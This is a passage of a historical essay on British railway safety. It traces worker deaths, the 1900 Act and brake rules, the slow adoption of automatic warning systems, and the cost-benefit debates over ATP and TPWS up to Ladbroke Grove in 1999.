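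| Occupation | Number employed | Deaths | Deaths per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shunters | 9,244 | 47 | 5.1 |
| Goods guards | 14,720 | 43 | 2.9 |
| Platelayers (track workers) | 63,360 | 122 | 1.9 |
| Signalmen | 25,543 | 9 | 0.4 |

(He gave the goods guards' rate as 3.92, but it is 2.9 by his own numbers.) Coal miners died at a rate of 1.28 per thousand. At the 1898 rate, a man who worked as a shunter for twenty years had about a one in ten chance of dying on the job. Deaths among shunters had risen from 25 in 1872 to 47, although the railways were carrying about twice the tonnage of goods.

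Shunters and goods guards, who did most of the coupling, accounted for 90 of the year's 542 deaths from all causes. Most of the deaths would have happened even with a perfect coupler, including those of platelayers hit by trains while working on the track.

The Commission concluded that deaths and injuries were unnecessarily high and "can, by means of authoritative action, be diminished". It had 187 coupler patents before it and could not say that any of them would suit British railways. So it recommended that Parliament give the Board power to make rules as good devices appeared, rather than require a particular device.

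### The Act of 1900

The *Railway Employment (Prevention of Accidents) Act 1900* followed this advice. The Board could make rules on twelve listed subjects, and on any other operation in which it found avoidable danger to workers. The list, in the Irish Statute Book, begins with brake levers on both sides of wagons and includes labels, the lighting of yards and the protection of men on the track. The general power was wide enough to cover couplers, so the Board could require them without going back to Parliament if a good one was invented. Inspectors could also now visit dangerous places where nobody had yet died.

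A company or wagon owner could challenge a rule before the Railway and Canal Commission, which had to consider whether the rule would materially interfere with trade.

Most of the objections in the Commons were old ones. Renshaw warned that new powers for the Board would divide responsibility for safety. Sir Joseph Pease, chairman of the North Eastern Railway, supported the bill but doubted that regulation did much. He compared deaths per thousand men in coal mines, which the Home Office regulated, with those on railways.

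| Years | Mines | Railways |
|---|---|---|
| 1876–81 | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| 1886–90 | 1.83 | 1.58 |
| 1896–98 | 1.37 | 1.24 |

The railways had improved slightly more without such rules, which is a fair reason not to expect too much of an Act. But the railway average does not show the rate for shunters, which was about four times as high.

Maddison worried instead that the Act allowed the Board to make rules but did not require it to. He wanted "shall" in place of "may". With a lax department, he said, the Act would not be worth the paper it was printed on.

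### Eleven years for a lever

The Board of Trade made its first rules in August 1902. *The Prevention of Accidents Rules, 1902* (1902) required companies to label both sides of a wagon, so that nobody had to cross to the far side to read a label. Other rules covered power brakes on engines, lighting, and pushing a wagon with a pole from an engine on the next track. In February 1904 the President of the Board reported 68 further inspections of yards and sidings, and said that the companies seemed generally willing to make the improvements the officers asked for (Hansard, 1904).

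Brake levers went differently, although the general manager of the London and North Western had accepted all twelve subjects before the Commission.

- In 1902 the companies appealed against the Board's draft rule, asking to keep brakes that a man could work from one side only, as Hansard (1902) records.
- In 1903 the tribunal heard objections to an amended rule and adjourned for experiments.
- In 1906 the committee on wagon brakes, made up of an inspector, a railway manager and a union leader, found no satisfactory brake that a man could both apply and release from either side. It settled for a lever on each side that released only the brake it had applied.
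- In 1907 the Board published another proposed rule, according to Hansard (1908).
- In February 1911 objections from railway companies and an association of coal freighters were still blocking a rule, according to Hansard (1911).

The Board made the rule later in 1911. Owners of more than 20,000 vehicles had up to twenty years to comply. Esbester found that the companies repeatedly obtained extensions until the government suspended the rules when war broke out in 1939.

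Obstruction explains only part of the delay. The Board had first asked for a brake that did not work well, and a lever linked across the wagon could injure a man on the far side. But the committee had a workable design in 1906, and by then about 172,000 company wagons already had brakes that men could apply from both sides. Brake levers became mandatory eleven years after the official recommendation and came into general use at least thirty-nine years after it.

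The Board never made a rule on automatic couplers. In 1904 it was running no experiments on them and expected none soon. A joint committee of the Board, the companies and the unions began considering them in 1906 but dropped the subject in December 1907, concluding that fitting them to existing wagons was impracticable. Esbester suspects that the companies steered the committee to that conclusion, but concedes that this is hard to prove.

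Moving vehicles killed an average of 462 workers a year from 1894 to 1897. The comparable figures are 410 for 1904, 390 for 1911 and 420 for 1913, an average about 12 per cent lower. The rules on lighting and labels may have helped, but the brake rule can have had little effect so soon. The law that made compensation for injured workers automatic from 1897 may also have contributed. By 1913 this compensation was costing the Great Western nearly £32,000 a year, six times what it paid to injured passengers.

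In 1913 the companies also began their own safety campaign, which required no new equipment. Magazine articles showed photographs of the wrong and right ways to do a job. In May 1914 the Board appointed a committee to consider whether the workers needed further legislation, but war broke out that summer and the committee never reported.

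## Automatic warnings for drivers

The block system and interlocking protected trains from signalmen's mistakes, and the automatic brake stopped trains that broke apart, but none of these warned a driver who missed a signal. In 1906 the Great Western Railway introduced a device that sounded a warning in the cab, and it soon made the device apply the brakes if the driver did not respond. Official committees recommended devices of this kind in 1922 and 1930. But hardly any main line outside the old Great Western had one in 1952, when an express ran past one signal at caution and two at danger at Harrow and 112 people died.

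### The Great Western's ramp

A driver has to start braking at the distant signal, because by the time he reaches the stop signal it may be too late. In fog or falling snow he could easily miss the distant signal. Companies therefore sent out fogsignalmen, who placed small explosive caps on the rail to warn drivers by noise. Fog often came down before the men reached their posts, and some died each year on the way there or back. According to Calvert's *The Great Western Railway Automatic Train Control* (2004), the Great Western developed its device mainly to do without fogsignalmen.

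The company's engineers laid a steel ramp, usually 40 feet long, between the rails about 440 yards before each distant signal. The ramp lifted a metal shoe under the engine by about an inch, opening a switch whose effect depended on the signal.

- If the signal was at caution, the ramp was electrically dead. Opening the switch cut the current to a magnet on the engine that held an air valve shut. The valve opened, and air rushed through a siren into the brake pipe, sounding the siren and applying the brakes. The driver could lift a handle to stop both. If he did nothing, the brakes stopped the train before the next stop signal.
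- If the signal was at clear, the signalman's lever had connected the ramp to a battery. The engine picked up current from the ramp, which held the valve shut and rang a bell in the cab.

A flat battery or a broken wire also cut the current to the magnet, which set off the siren and the brakes. The automatic brake was safe for much the same reason. The dangerous fault was stray electricity reaching a dead ramp, because it rang the bell at a caution signal.

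The company first tried the device on the Henley branch, then installed it on the 22-mile Fairford branch, where it took down the distant signals. It kept the distant signals on later installations. By December 1908 it had 168 ramps on the lines between Paddington and Reading. Calvert thinks the device worked the brakes from the start, because the siren used the vacuum in the brake pipe. But a 1931 trade journal article, *Automatic Train Control on Great Western of England*, describes the Fairford version as a warning without brakes, and the signalling history *Automatic Warning System (AWS)* dates the automatic braking to around 1910.

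### Magnets instead of a ramp

The Hudd system, which dates from 1930, needed no contact between the engine and the track. The engine first passed over a permanent magnet, which flipped a small magnetic switch in a receiver under the engine and started the siren. It then passed over an electromagnet. If the signal was at clear, current in the electromagnet flipped the switch back before the brakes could act, and the driver heard only a short blast. If the signal was at caution, there was no current, so the siren kept sounding and the brakes came on unless the driver cancelled them.

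British Railways later combined the Great Western's sounds with Hudd's magnets in the Automatic Warning System (AWS).

| | Great Western | Hudd | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between track and engine | Ramp and shoe | Magnets | Magnets |
| Sound for clear | Bell | Short blast | Bell |
| Sound for caution | Siren | Long blast | Horn |
| Visible reminder after the driver cancels | No | Yes | Yes |
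| Main weakness | Could give a false clear on electrified lines | Two sounds too much alike | Same warning for several different signals |

The weakness of AWS matters most on busy lines with colour-light signals. On these lines, a red light means stop, a single yellow means the next signal is red, and a double yellow gives an earlier warning. AWS sounds the same horn for all three. Trains on crowded routes often run for miles under double yellows, and a driver may cancel so many warnings that he does it without thinking.

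With all three devices, a driver who had cancelled the warning could still pass the signal and hit the train ahead. At Norton Fitzwarren in 1940, 27 people died after a Great Western driver failed to act on the warning. Only a later device, TPWS, would brake a train at a red signal even if the driver had cancelled the warning.

### The committees of 1922 and 1930

The Ministry of Transport took over railway safety from the Board of Trade in 1919, and a committee on train control reported to it in April 1922. An American signalling journal summarised the findings in *Train Control Approved by the British*. The committee had analysed 193 accidents from the previous ten years and thought train control could have prevented or lessened 71 of them (37 per cent). In 56 of those, a driver had failed to see or obey a signal.

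| Where the device would have had to act | Accidents |
|---|---|
| At the distant signal | 7 |
| At either the distant or the stop signal | 18 |
| At the stop signal | 31 |

By this count, a device like the Great Western's, which acted at distant signals, would have helped in only 25 of the 56 cases. The committee wanted control at both distant and stop signals, but advised companies that could not afford both to begin with selected stop signals.

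Counting accidents was probably the wrong way to set the priority. A train that starts from a station against a red signal is usually moving slowly, whereas one that misses a distant signal may hit something at full speed. The safety margin beyond a stop signal was usually only 440 yards, and the committee noted that an express that began braking at the signal might not stop within that distance. When inspectors later counted deaths instead, warnings at distant signals ranked well ahead.

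The committee put the cost of the full scheme at £4.66 million, plus £407,000 a year for maintenance and renewals. Fitting 23,000 engines made up about half of the initial cost. The committee recommended gradual adoption, but only after the companies had agreed on a standard, so that any engine could use the equipment on any line. This condition was sensible, but it also gave each company a reason to wait for the others.

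In November 1927 the minister appointed a second committee under Colonel Sir John Pringle, the Chief Inspecting Officer of Railways, as Hansard records. It held seventy general meetings, according to The New Zealand Railways Magazine's *Our London Letter* (1931), and reported in November 1930. The trade journal editorial *British Report on Automatic Train Control* gives its conclusions. The committee thought the Great Western's ramp was the only system so far proved suitable for Britain, and found it reliable enough even in snow and ice. It approved the Hudd system for trial. It rejected the American systems as too delicate or too expensive, and declined invitations to see them.

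The Pringle committee preferred automatic control to what it called indirect methods, such as brighter and better-placed signals, but it left each railway to decide what to do.

The editorial's unit costs, converted from dollars, are about £70 for a ramp wired to a signal box, £15 for a ramp that always gave a warning, and £52 for an engine. Britain then had 22,903 steam engines and 24,674 distant signals, of which 2,225 stood permanently at caution. Equipping all the engines and signals would have cost about £2.8 million.

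### Why the other companies waited

Mergers in 1923 had left four companies with nearly all of the railways. One of them, the Great Western, went ahead with automatic warnings on its own. In 1931 it was extending its system from 372 miles of track to 2,130 and fitting it to about 2,000 more engines, at a cost of around $1 million, or a little over £200,000. By 1938 it had equipped all of its main lines.

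The other three companies told the ministry that the expense was too great for the small number of accidents it would prevent. They also pointed out that the Great Western's system was already twenty years old and that newer equipment was on trial. They preferred to improve signals and install track circuits, which detect trains by passing a weak current through the rails. Track circuits prevent a signalman from forgetting a train. In a 1939 speech to shareholders, printed in The Spectator, Lord Stamp, chairman of the London Midland and Scottish, described them as the company's main safety policy.

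These alternatives were also more profitable. Unlike a warning in the cab, colour-light signals with continuous track circuits let a company run more trains. Electric signal lamps were bright enough that companies did not need fogsignalmen at those signals, so a company that bought the lamps got much of the saving that had attracted the Great Western to its ramp.

The technical objections were partly valid, mainly for the Southern Railway. On electrified lines, stray currents could make a dead ramp live and ring the bell at a caution signal, and the ramps came too close to the motors under electric trains. But most main lines on the other two railways still used steam trains. Engineers later worried that ramps would get in the way of snowploughs in the north, but this was a weaker objection because the Pringle committee had already found that the system worked in snow.

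Progress elsewhere was slow. The London Midland and Scottish began fitting the Hudd system to its line from London to Tilbury and Southend in 1937. After 35 people died at Castlecary in Scotland that December, the London and North Eastern started fitting it between Edinburgh and Glasgow, but the war stopped the work. In February 1938 the Minister of Transport told the Commons that he had "no power to compel" any company to use train control, according to Hansard. On 30 September 1945 an express at Bourne End in Hertfordshire took a slow-speed turnout too fast after its driver disregarded a colour-light distant signal in clear daylight, and 43 people died. Three weeks later a new minister told the Commons that he would not feel justified in requiring a particular type of train control because the experts disagreed, according to Hansard.

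### Harrow and Wealdstone

On the morning of 8 October 1952, a local train from Tring to London, with about 800 passengers, was standing on the fast line at Harrow and Wealdstone station. The signalman had sent it there ahead of a late overnight express from Perth. The Ministry of Transport's *Report on the Double Collision which occurred on 8th October, 1952* (1953), by Lieutenant Colonel G. R. S. Wilson, then the Chief Inspecting Officer, describes in detail what followed.

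The distant signal, 2,102 yards before the point of collision, showed yellow for caution, and the two stop signals after it were at danger. The driver of the Perth train passed all three in patchy fog, and his train hit the back of the local train at 50 to 60 miles an hour. A second or two later, an express for Liverpool, travelling at nearly 60 in the other direction, ran into the wreckage. The collisions crushed thirteen vehicles into a heap 45 yards long and 30 feet high. Of the 112 people who died, 36 were railway staff travelling to work as passengers.

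Wilson cleared the signalman, who had followed the rules. Tests found no fault in the signals, and the brakes had come on only at the last moment. The driver had been alert a few minutes earlier, when he acknowledged a fogsignalman at Bushey. In the fog he could have seen the yellow light for only about four seconds. Because the driver and fireman both died, Wilson could only suggest that the driver's concentration had lapsed for some reason, perhaps a trivial one.

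The West Coast main line through Harrow had more modern signalling controls than any other long-distance British route. These controls prevented signalmen's mistakes, but the signalman at Harrow had made none. A warning device would have sounded at the yellow signal and applied the brakes. In a test the following spring, the new British Railways equipment stopped a train that had passed a caution signal at 93 miles an hour, even though the engine was still under power and the driver took no action.

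Wilson also reviewed the 640 train accidents that inspectors had formally investigated from 1912 to 1952, in which 1,416 people died. He judged that warning devices might have prevented or lessened 66 of them (10 per cent), in which 399 people died (28 per cent of the deaths). Adding much more elaborate equipment, including automatic stops at red signals, would have raised that share of deaths only to 36 per cent. Without Harrow, the figure for warning devices falls to 287 of 1,304 deaths, or 22 per cent.

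These numbers also make the companies' argument about cost easier to understand. By 1953 the plan was to equip 5,320 miles of route for £17.3 million, with annual charges of £2.2 million. If the devices prevented deaths at the average rate since 1912, the cost of each would be

£2,200,000 ÷ (399 / 41) ≈ £226,000

This leaves out injuries, wrecked trains and blocked lines, all of which were expensive. It was a large sum in 1953, but Wilson still wrote that the railways should spend the money "without hesitation". The plan cost about six times what covering the whole country would have cost at 1930 unit prices, although prices had risen a great deal and the new equipment was more complicated.

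Three weeks after the accident, an MP asked how the Great Western's old lines, by then the Western Region of British Railways, compared with the London Midland Region. According to the minister's reply in Hansard, from 1948 to 1951 one passenger died in a train accident for about every 18 million carried on the London Midland, and none died on the Western. Four years is a short period for such rare events, and the figures include accidents that no warning could have prevented. Still, Wilson had no doubt that the device had contributed substantially to the Great Western's safety record.

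### One owner, eight more years

The government nationalised the railways in January 1948. According to Hansard, the Labour MP James Callaghan later told the Commons that only nationalisation had ended the "inter-company jealousy" that had held up train control for forty years. The new British Transport Commission accepted the principle of train control within a year. The Railway Executive, which ran the trains under the Commission, proposed to spend £6 million over six years. But the minister did not approve the design until 1956.

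Much of the delay came from choosing one standard for the whole country. The Great Western had needed something that worked on its own steam lines, but the Executive needed equipment that would also suit electric trains, other types of engine brake and a variety of cabs, and would last for decades. It rejected the ramp mainly because of electrification, and the Hudd system because drivers could not easily tell its two sounds apart. In August 1948 it proposed a compromise between the two systems.

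The inspectors did not object to the new design in principle, but wanted at least a year of large-scale trials. They also strongly advised the Executive not to discard the ramp before looking thoroughly for a way to protect it from stray currents. Wilson thought the Executive's choice was defensible for the long term, but noted that other steam lines could have used the ramp with comparatively little modification. Fitting it there in the meantime would have meant equipping some lines and engines twice, and the Executive preferred to wait for the final design.

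The trials, on the line from Barnet to Huntingdon, went badly. Engineers fitted 54 engines by December 1950 and spent much of the following year tracing electrical faults. A technical committee took over in April 1951, and its designers had a new control unit almost ready when the Harrow collision happened. One of them, Currey, recalled in *The B.T.C. Automatic Train Control System* (1958) that he arrived at King's Cross for the unit's second run and found most of London's press photographers on the platform.

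Publicity helped preserve the visual reminder, which the designers had included against their instructions. It stood out so clearly in newspaper photographs that nobody could easily remove it afterwards. But after the successful runs, managers ordered the same equipment for 54 engines, although the designers protested that the rest of it was only makeshift. Currey wrote that they then spent a year correcting its faults and did almost no new design work, and that it later broke down so completely that they had to remove it from nearly all the engines. Pressure to act after the accident delayed the design that British Railways eventually used.

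Callaghan complained to a later minister, Harold Watkinson, that MPs had been hearing the same answers for six years. Hansard records Watkinson's reply that "my inspecting officers are responsible for this delay" and that he would install only a system that was as free of faults as possible. He had good reason to be careful, since drivers who came to trust the bell would be in danger if it ever rang wrongly. Blaming the inspectors was less fair, because they had urged the Executive in 1948 not to give up on the proven system too soon.

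Wilson had listed other pressures, including a shortage of technical staff and competition from rearmament and exports for engineering work. The railways wanted the same skilled signal engineers for track circuits. Nationalisation ended competition between companies, but the new owner still had to ration money and staff, and nobody had given it a deadline.

### Approval, Lewisham and the Southern Region

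At the beginning of 1956, British Railways had automatic train control on 3,030 miles of track, all but 77 of them on the former Great Western lines and the Tilbury line, according to Hansard. The minister gave the new system conditional approval that May and final approval in November. In June 1957 he told the Commons that the Commission planned to equip more than 1,300 miles of route and some 10,000 engines by the end of 1962 (Hansard, *automatic train control*, 1957).

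On 4 December 1957 a steam express from Cannon Street to Ramsgate passed a red colour-light signal in dense fog near St Johns station, Lewisham. It hit a standing electric train at about 30 miles an hour and knocked out a column of a railway bridge, and the bridge fell on to the express. Ninety people died, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report on the Collision which occurred on 4th December 1957* (1958). The fireman was shovelling coal and had not looked for the two signals before the red one, because the driver could normally see them easily. The driver said he could scarcely see anything. He was tried for manslaughter and, as after Armagh, one jury could not agree and a second acquitted him.

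The line belonged to the Southern Region, whose predecessor had argued that a succession of colour lights made train control less necessary. Wilson had accepted that this argument had some merit, but wrote that colour lights were not an equal substitute for train control. Lewisham had colour lights, but the fog hid them. AWS would have sounded a horn before each signal that was not green.

Two weeks later an MP asked Watkinson to direct the Commission to speed up the programme and to give it a grant to do so. According to Hansard, Watkinson refused because the Commission had promised to do all it could despite recent limits on capital spending.

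| Date | Miles of route with train control |
|---|---|
| 1948 | 1,393 |
| June 1953 | 1,393 |
| November 1958 | 1,500 |
| End of 1958 (expected) | about 1,700 |

The mileage equipped with automatic warnings grew by only about a hundred miles in the first ten years of public ownership, according to 1958 figures (Hansard). The pace then picked up. Engineers installed the wiring on 191 miles in the six months to October 1958, and the minister said the work was rather ahead of schedule (Hansard).

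The Southern Region held out much longer. It worried that its drivers would cancel warnings out of habit, and in the late 1960s it tried its own system between Southampton and Bournemouth. That system repeated the signal in the cab, and the driver had to press the matching button. The objection was serious, but the region used it to justify having no warnings on most of its lines. In 1975 the British Railways Board, which by then ran the railways, ended the experiment and told the region to fit AWS, sixty-nine years after the Great Western's first ramps.

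### No legal duty

Parliament does not appear to have required AWS on main lines at any time before 1999. In 1950 the ministry revised its Requirements, the successor to the Board of Trade's memoranda for new lines. The revision called for automatic stops on urban electric railways in tunnels, but described warning equipment as "desirable on important main lines". The 1956 approval allowed British Railways to use AWS but did not oblige it to. The 1975 decision was an instruction from the British Railways Board to one of its regions.

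| | Warning devices for drivers |
|---|---|
| First working use | 1906, with automatic braking by about 1910 |
| First official recommendation, at the latest | 1922 |
| Mandate | none before 1999 |
| General use | after 1975 |

Before nationalisation, the minister had no power to order train control. Afterwards he probably did. When MPs asked him in 1952 to use his power of direction under the Transport Act 1947, he declined but did not say that he lacked the power.

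The United States took the opposite course. After gaining wider powers in 1920, the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, ordered companies to install train control on selected passenger lines. Calvert writes that the companies resented the order, that most chose the cheapest system the regulator would accept, and that very few installed more than they had to. Viscount Sandon had predicted this effect in 1879, when he argued against a legal standard for brakes. But the order also led the Pennsylvania Railroad to develop signals inside the cab that changed continuously with the state of the line ahead. It had them on all its main lines well before the Second World War, when the Great Western was the only British railway with extensive train control on its main lines.

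## Automatic braking at red signals

AWS brakes a train only if the driver fails to respond to the horn. Once he has pressed the button, which he may do out of habit, nothing stops him from passing a red signal. By the late 1980s, drivers on British Rail, the nationalised railway, were passing red signals about 800 times a year, according to Hidden's *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (1989). Few of these errors led to a collision. But Evans's *The economics of railway safety* (2013) found that such errors were the most common known cause of fatal train collisions and derailments in Europe from 1990 to 2010, causing 61 of the 167 accidents whose cause he could establish.

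The remedy was automatic train protection (ATP), which a driver cannot cancel. In August 1986 Major Rose, the Chief Inspecting Officer of Railways, wrote that "some form of automatic train protection will have to come". Ministers made a rule in July 1999, but in practice it required a cheaper device on most of the network. Two months later 31 people died in a collision at Ladbroke Grove in west London.

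### How ATP works

An ATP computer on the train stores the train's length, weight and braking performance. Equipment on the track sends it the gradient, the speed limit and the distance to the point where the train must stop. From these it works out the highest speed v at which the train can still stop in the remaining distance d, if the brakes slow it at a rate a:

v = √(2ad)

Woodland (2004), in *Optimisation of Automatic Train Protection Systems*, assumed that a main line train brakes at 0.88 metres per second per second when ATP intervenes. At that rate, a train 1,000 metres from a red signal may travel at up to 94 miles an hour, and a train 250 metres away at up to 47. If the train goes any faster, the computer applies the brakes, whatever the driver does. Real systems also allow a margin for the time the brakes take to act.

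A continuous system sends this information to the train all the time, through the rails or wire loops beside them, while an intermittent system sends it only at beacons along the track. Intermittent systems are cheaper and easier to add to existing signals, but they respond more slowly. If a signal clears after the train has passed a beacon, the computer may keep restricting the train until the next beacon.

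### Clapham Junction

In January 1988 Maurice Holmes, British Rail's director of operations, warned a senior colleague that closer commercial scrutiny was holding up investment in safety. He did not want it to take a major disaster to make the railway buy modern equipment. That November the railway's executive agreed to install ATP over ten years. It chose a selective, intermittent system that would cover about 80 per cent of passenger miles for £140 million, rather than a comprehensive, continuous one for £380 million.

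A month later, on 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train ran into the back of a stationary one near Clapham Junction in London and then hit a third train. Thirty-five people died. The driver had obeyed every signal. During rewiring, a technician had left an old wire attached at one end, and its loose end touched its former terminal. Current through the wire bypassed the circuit that detected trains, so the signal did not turn red when a train stood beyond it.

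ATP would not have prevented this collision, because it takes its information from the signals and would have repeated the error, as AWS did. Hidden, the barrister who led the inquiry, said so, but he had also examined how the railway decided to spend money on safety, and he thought ATP too important to delay. He recommended that British Rail install it fully within five years of choosing a system, starting with the busiest lines. British Rail was due to choose in 1991, so the deadline was 1996 or 1997.

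He said he set a deadline because parts of the network still lacked AWS thirty years after the railway had begun to install it. He feared that if no serious accident of the kind ATP prevents happened before 1991, "the urgency may be lost". So he also asked British Rail to report its progress to the Inspectorate every six months.

Hidden found the Inspectorate's legal powers weak. A railway that failed to submit new works for approval faced a penalty of only £20 a day, the same sum Parliament had set in 1842 for opening a line in defiance of the Board of Trade. He also doubted that the Inspectorate could use the general safety law of 1974 to make a railway install particular equipment to protect passengers.

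### The value of preventing a fatality

British Rail built its two pilot schemes in the early 1990s, on the Great Western main line and the Chiltern line out of London. By 1994 both had proved technically workable, but the railway's managers had concluded that ATP cost far too much for what it would achieve.

They reached this conclusion by cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the benefits of a project in money and compares them with the cost. For safety equipment this requires a value of preventing a fatality. That is not a price for any particular person's life. It is based on what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay £7.84 to cut their risk by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay £784,000 to prevent, on average, one death. Evans uses that figure in his summary of the 1994 analysis, which gives all amounts at their present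 value over twenty years:

- ATP would cost £482 million.
- It would prevent deaths and injuries worth £25 million.
- It would save £32 million in damage and disruption.

The benefits therefore came to £57 million, or 12 per cent of the cost. The cost per life saved is the cost of the system, less the savings on damage, divided by the number of deaths it would prevent:

(£482m − £32m) ÷ (£25m ÷ £0.784m) = £450m ÷ 31.9 ≈ £14 million

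The total of 31.9 deaths includes injuries, with each serious injury counted as a tenth of a death. BBC News (1999) reported the same figure of £14 million per life, about eighteen times the official value.

On 30 March 1995 the Transport Secretary, Dr Mawhinney, announced that ATP would not be fitted across the whole network (Hansard, 1995). He said it could prevent only about 3 per cent of deaths and injuries on the railways, excluding trespassers and suicides. The two pilot lines would keep it, and new high-speed lines would have it as standard. He also mentioned a project to make AWS brake a train that approached a red signal too fast. That project became the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS).

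### Was the decision right?

The Health and Safety Commission, which by then oversaw the Inspectorate, told Mawhinney that other safety investments would save more lives than ATP for the same money. The law also supported rejecting ATP. Since 1974 employers had been required to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Evans traces the meaning of this phrase to a 1949 judgment about the death of a coal miner, which held that an employer need not act if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. ATP would have cost more than eight times its estimated benefits.

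British Rail had admitted a serious gap in its analysis. The worst recent accident that ATP could have prevented, at Paisley in 1979, had killed seven people, though accidents at Harrow and Lewisham in the 1950s had killed far more. British Rail's 1994 report acknowledged that one could easily imagine an accident with ten times as many deaths as Paisley, but found "no ready way in which it could be quantified" (quoted in Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004, *Evaluating train protection systems*).

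Riddington and colleagues tried to quantify it for the line from Paddington to Didcot, west of London. Their work grew out of the public inquiries into later crashes. They simulated periods of at least twenty years, 1,000 times for each set of assumptions. For each year they drew a random number of accidents, then drew the severity of each one from a distribution based on 480 cases. Of these, 400 harmed hardly anyone and one was equivalent to between 25 and 50 deaths.

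| Discount rate | Value of preventing a fatality | Share of runs in which ATP paid for itself | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | £1.0m | 10% | −£6.4m |
| 6% | £2.5m | 25% | −£1.0m |
| 3% (their preferred case) | £2.5m | 48% | +£10.8m |
| 3% | £3.3m | 61% | +£25.2m |

The discount rate is the percentage by which an analyst marks down future benefits for each year of waiting. At 8 per cent, a pound's worth of safety in twenty years' time counts as 21 pence today, and at 3 per cent as 55 pence, so the rate matters a great deal for equipment that lasts decades. The estimates in the two lower rows of the table are also based on more drivers passing red signals and faster traffic growth, so the change in the discount rate does not explain the whole difference.

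The changes in these assumptions improved the result more than the simulation did. An ordinary average that included rare disasters would have given much the same net benefit. But the simulation shows why the decision was hard to judge from experience. In the preferred case, the average net benefit is well above zero and the median is slightly below it. Most simulated periods had no disaster, so ATP appeared not to be worth its cost, but its benefits far exceeded its cost in the few periods with a terrible crash.

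The case for ATP is also much stronger on a busy line out of London than across the whole network. For the network, the cost exceeds the benefits even under more favourable assumptions. If the benefits arrive evenly over twenty years, a 3 per cent discount rate raises their value from £57 million to about £86 million, which is still less than a fifth of the cost.

The forecast of deaths was somewhat too low. Without discounting and spread evenly over time, it implies a little over three deaths a year, or about 29 from 1995 to 2003. In those nine years, 39 people died and many more were injured in three collisions after drivers had passed red signals. Even if the benefits had been twice the forecast, they would have covered less than a quarter of the cost. On these figures, Evans's view after Ladbroke Grove that the decision had been correct is defensible.

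A better objection, held by many people, is that a railway should prevent any accident it knows how to prevent, particularly when the victims are passengers who can do nothing to protect themselves. Evans replies that this takes no account of the size of the risk or the cost. Surveys he cites found that people valued preventing a death on the railways about as much as preventing one on the roads, even just after Ladbroke Grove. Another better objection is that an analysis of the whole network was the wrong test. Mawhinney accepted that ATP might be worth its cost on some lines. But in 1998 consultants studied the line out of Paddington for Thames Trains, which ran local services there, and also concluded that ATP was not cost-effective.

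### Southall and the rule of 1999

On 8 August 1996 a driver passed a red signal at Watford South Junction, north of London, and his train stopped across the path of another. One passenger died in the collision. The Health and Safety Executive's *Report into the railway accident at Watford South Junction* (1998) found that ATP would have prevented it. The Executive (HSE), which carried out the Commission's work and included the Inspectorate, asked Railtrack, the company that then owned the track, to review its cost-benefit analysis in light of recent accidents. HSE had to hold the report back for more than a year because prosecutors had charged the driver with manslaughter. The jury acquitted him, as juries had acquitted the men tried after Armagh and Lewisham.

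On 19 September 1997 an express from South Wales to London passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train that was crossing its path. Seven people died. The express was on one of the two pilot lines and carried ATP equipment, but the equipment was switched off and the train's AWS was not working. In February 1998 ministers asked the Commission and HSE to prepare proposals on train protection and old carriages.

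The result was *The Railway Safety Regulations 1999* (1999), which ministers made on 30 July 1999 and laid before Parliament on 10 August. The Regulations barred trains from running without a train protection system after the end of 2003. A minister summarised the requirement in Hansard (2002) as ATP where it was reasonably practicable and TPWS otherwise. British Rail's analysis had already found that ATP was not reasonably practicable for most of the network, so the Regulations in effect mandated TPWS.

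TPWS does part of ATP's job. Pairs of wire loops lie between the rails on the approach to a signal and are live when the signal is red. A train starts a timer as it crosses the first loop. If it reaches the second before the time is up, it is going too fast and the brakes come on. Another pair of loops at the signal brakes any train that passes it at red. Unlike with AWS, the driver cannot cancel the braking in advance. But TPWS checks a train's speed at only one or two places, and a very fast train may still run past the signal and reach the danger beyond it. Railtrack also did not have to fit TPWS at every signal. According to *Train Protection & Warning System (TPWS)*, a reference page on a signalling website, the criteria for choosing signals aimed mainly to prevent head-on and side-on collisions, which happen where routes meet.

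In 1999 Railtrack expected TPWS to prevent about 65 per cent of the relevant accidents for about 20 per cent of the cost of ATP, but TPWS turned out to cost much more. The first three rows and the benefit shares in this table come from Evans, and the last row repeats the earlier calculation for each system.

| | ATP, 1994 estimate | TPWS, 2002 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £482m | £550m |
| Deaths and injuries prevented | £25m | £59m |
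| Damage and disruption avoided | £32m | £40m |
| Value of preventing a fatality | £0.784m | £1.25m |
| Benefits as a share of cost | 12% | 18% |
| Cost per life saved | £14m | £11m |

TPWS does not look like much better value than ATP, which the government had rejected. The comparison slightly favours TPWS because Evans did not discount its benefits, but he also thinks the 1994 estimate of ATP's cost was too low, which favours ATP. According to Hansard (2002), HSE used a higher value for preventing a fatality, £2.65 million, when it assessed TPWS. Using that value would raise the benefits to about 30 per cent of the cost, so the Regulations still required the railways to spend far more than the official method could justify. Evans writes that the Regulations sidestepped the question of whether TPWS was reasonably practicable.

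The United States went further in 2008, when Congress ordered railways to install their version of ATP after a driver passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and 25 people died. Congress set a deadline of 2015 and later extended it. The federal regulator estimated the safety benefits at 5 per cent of the cost.

### Ladbroke Grove

On 5 October 1999, a Thames Trains service leaving Paddington passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and ran almost head-on into an incoming express, killing 31 people. The Thames train had the Automatic Warning System (AWS), but its driver had cancelled the warning. Only the express had Automatic Train Protection (ATP), which could not stop the other train.

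The Ladbroke Grove collision happened 67 days after ministers made the Regulations requiring TPWS, whereas the Act that followed Armagh came 79 days after the collision. The Regulations followed eight deaths at Watford and Southall, but people often assume they came after the 31 deaths at Ladbroke Grove. Even the rail regulator's page *Signalling system evolution and historical context* describes them as putting into law an approach that a public inquiry recommended after Ladbroke Grove. That inquiry reported twenty months after ministers made the Regulations.

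The deadline was still more than four years away, and hardly any trains had the equipment. Within days of the crash, the government asked Sir David Davies, head of the Royal Academy of Engineering, to review the available systems. At a rail safety summit on 30 November, the train operators agreed to equip 33 per cent of trains by the end of 2001, 75 per cent by the end of 2002 and the rest by the end of 2003, according to Hansard (2000). Railtrack agreed to a target of 12,000 equipped sites on the track by the end of 2002. The crash led to these interim targets but did not change the final deadline.

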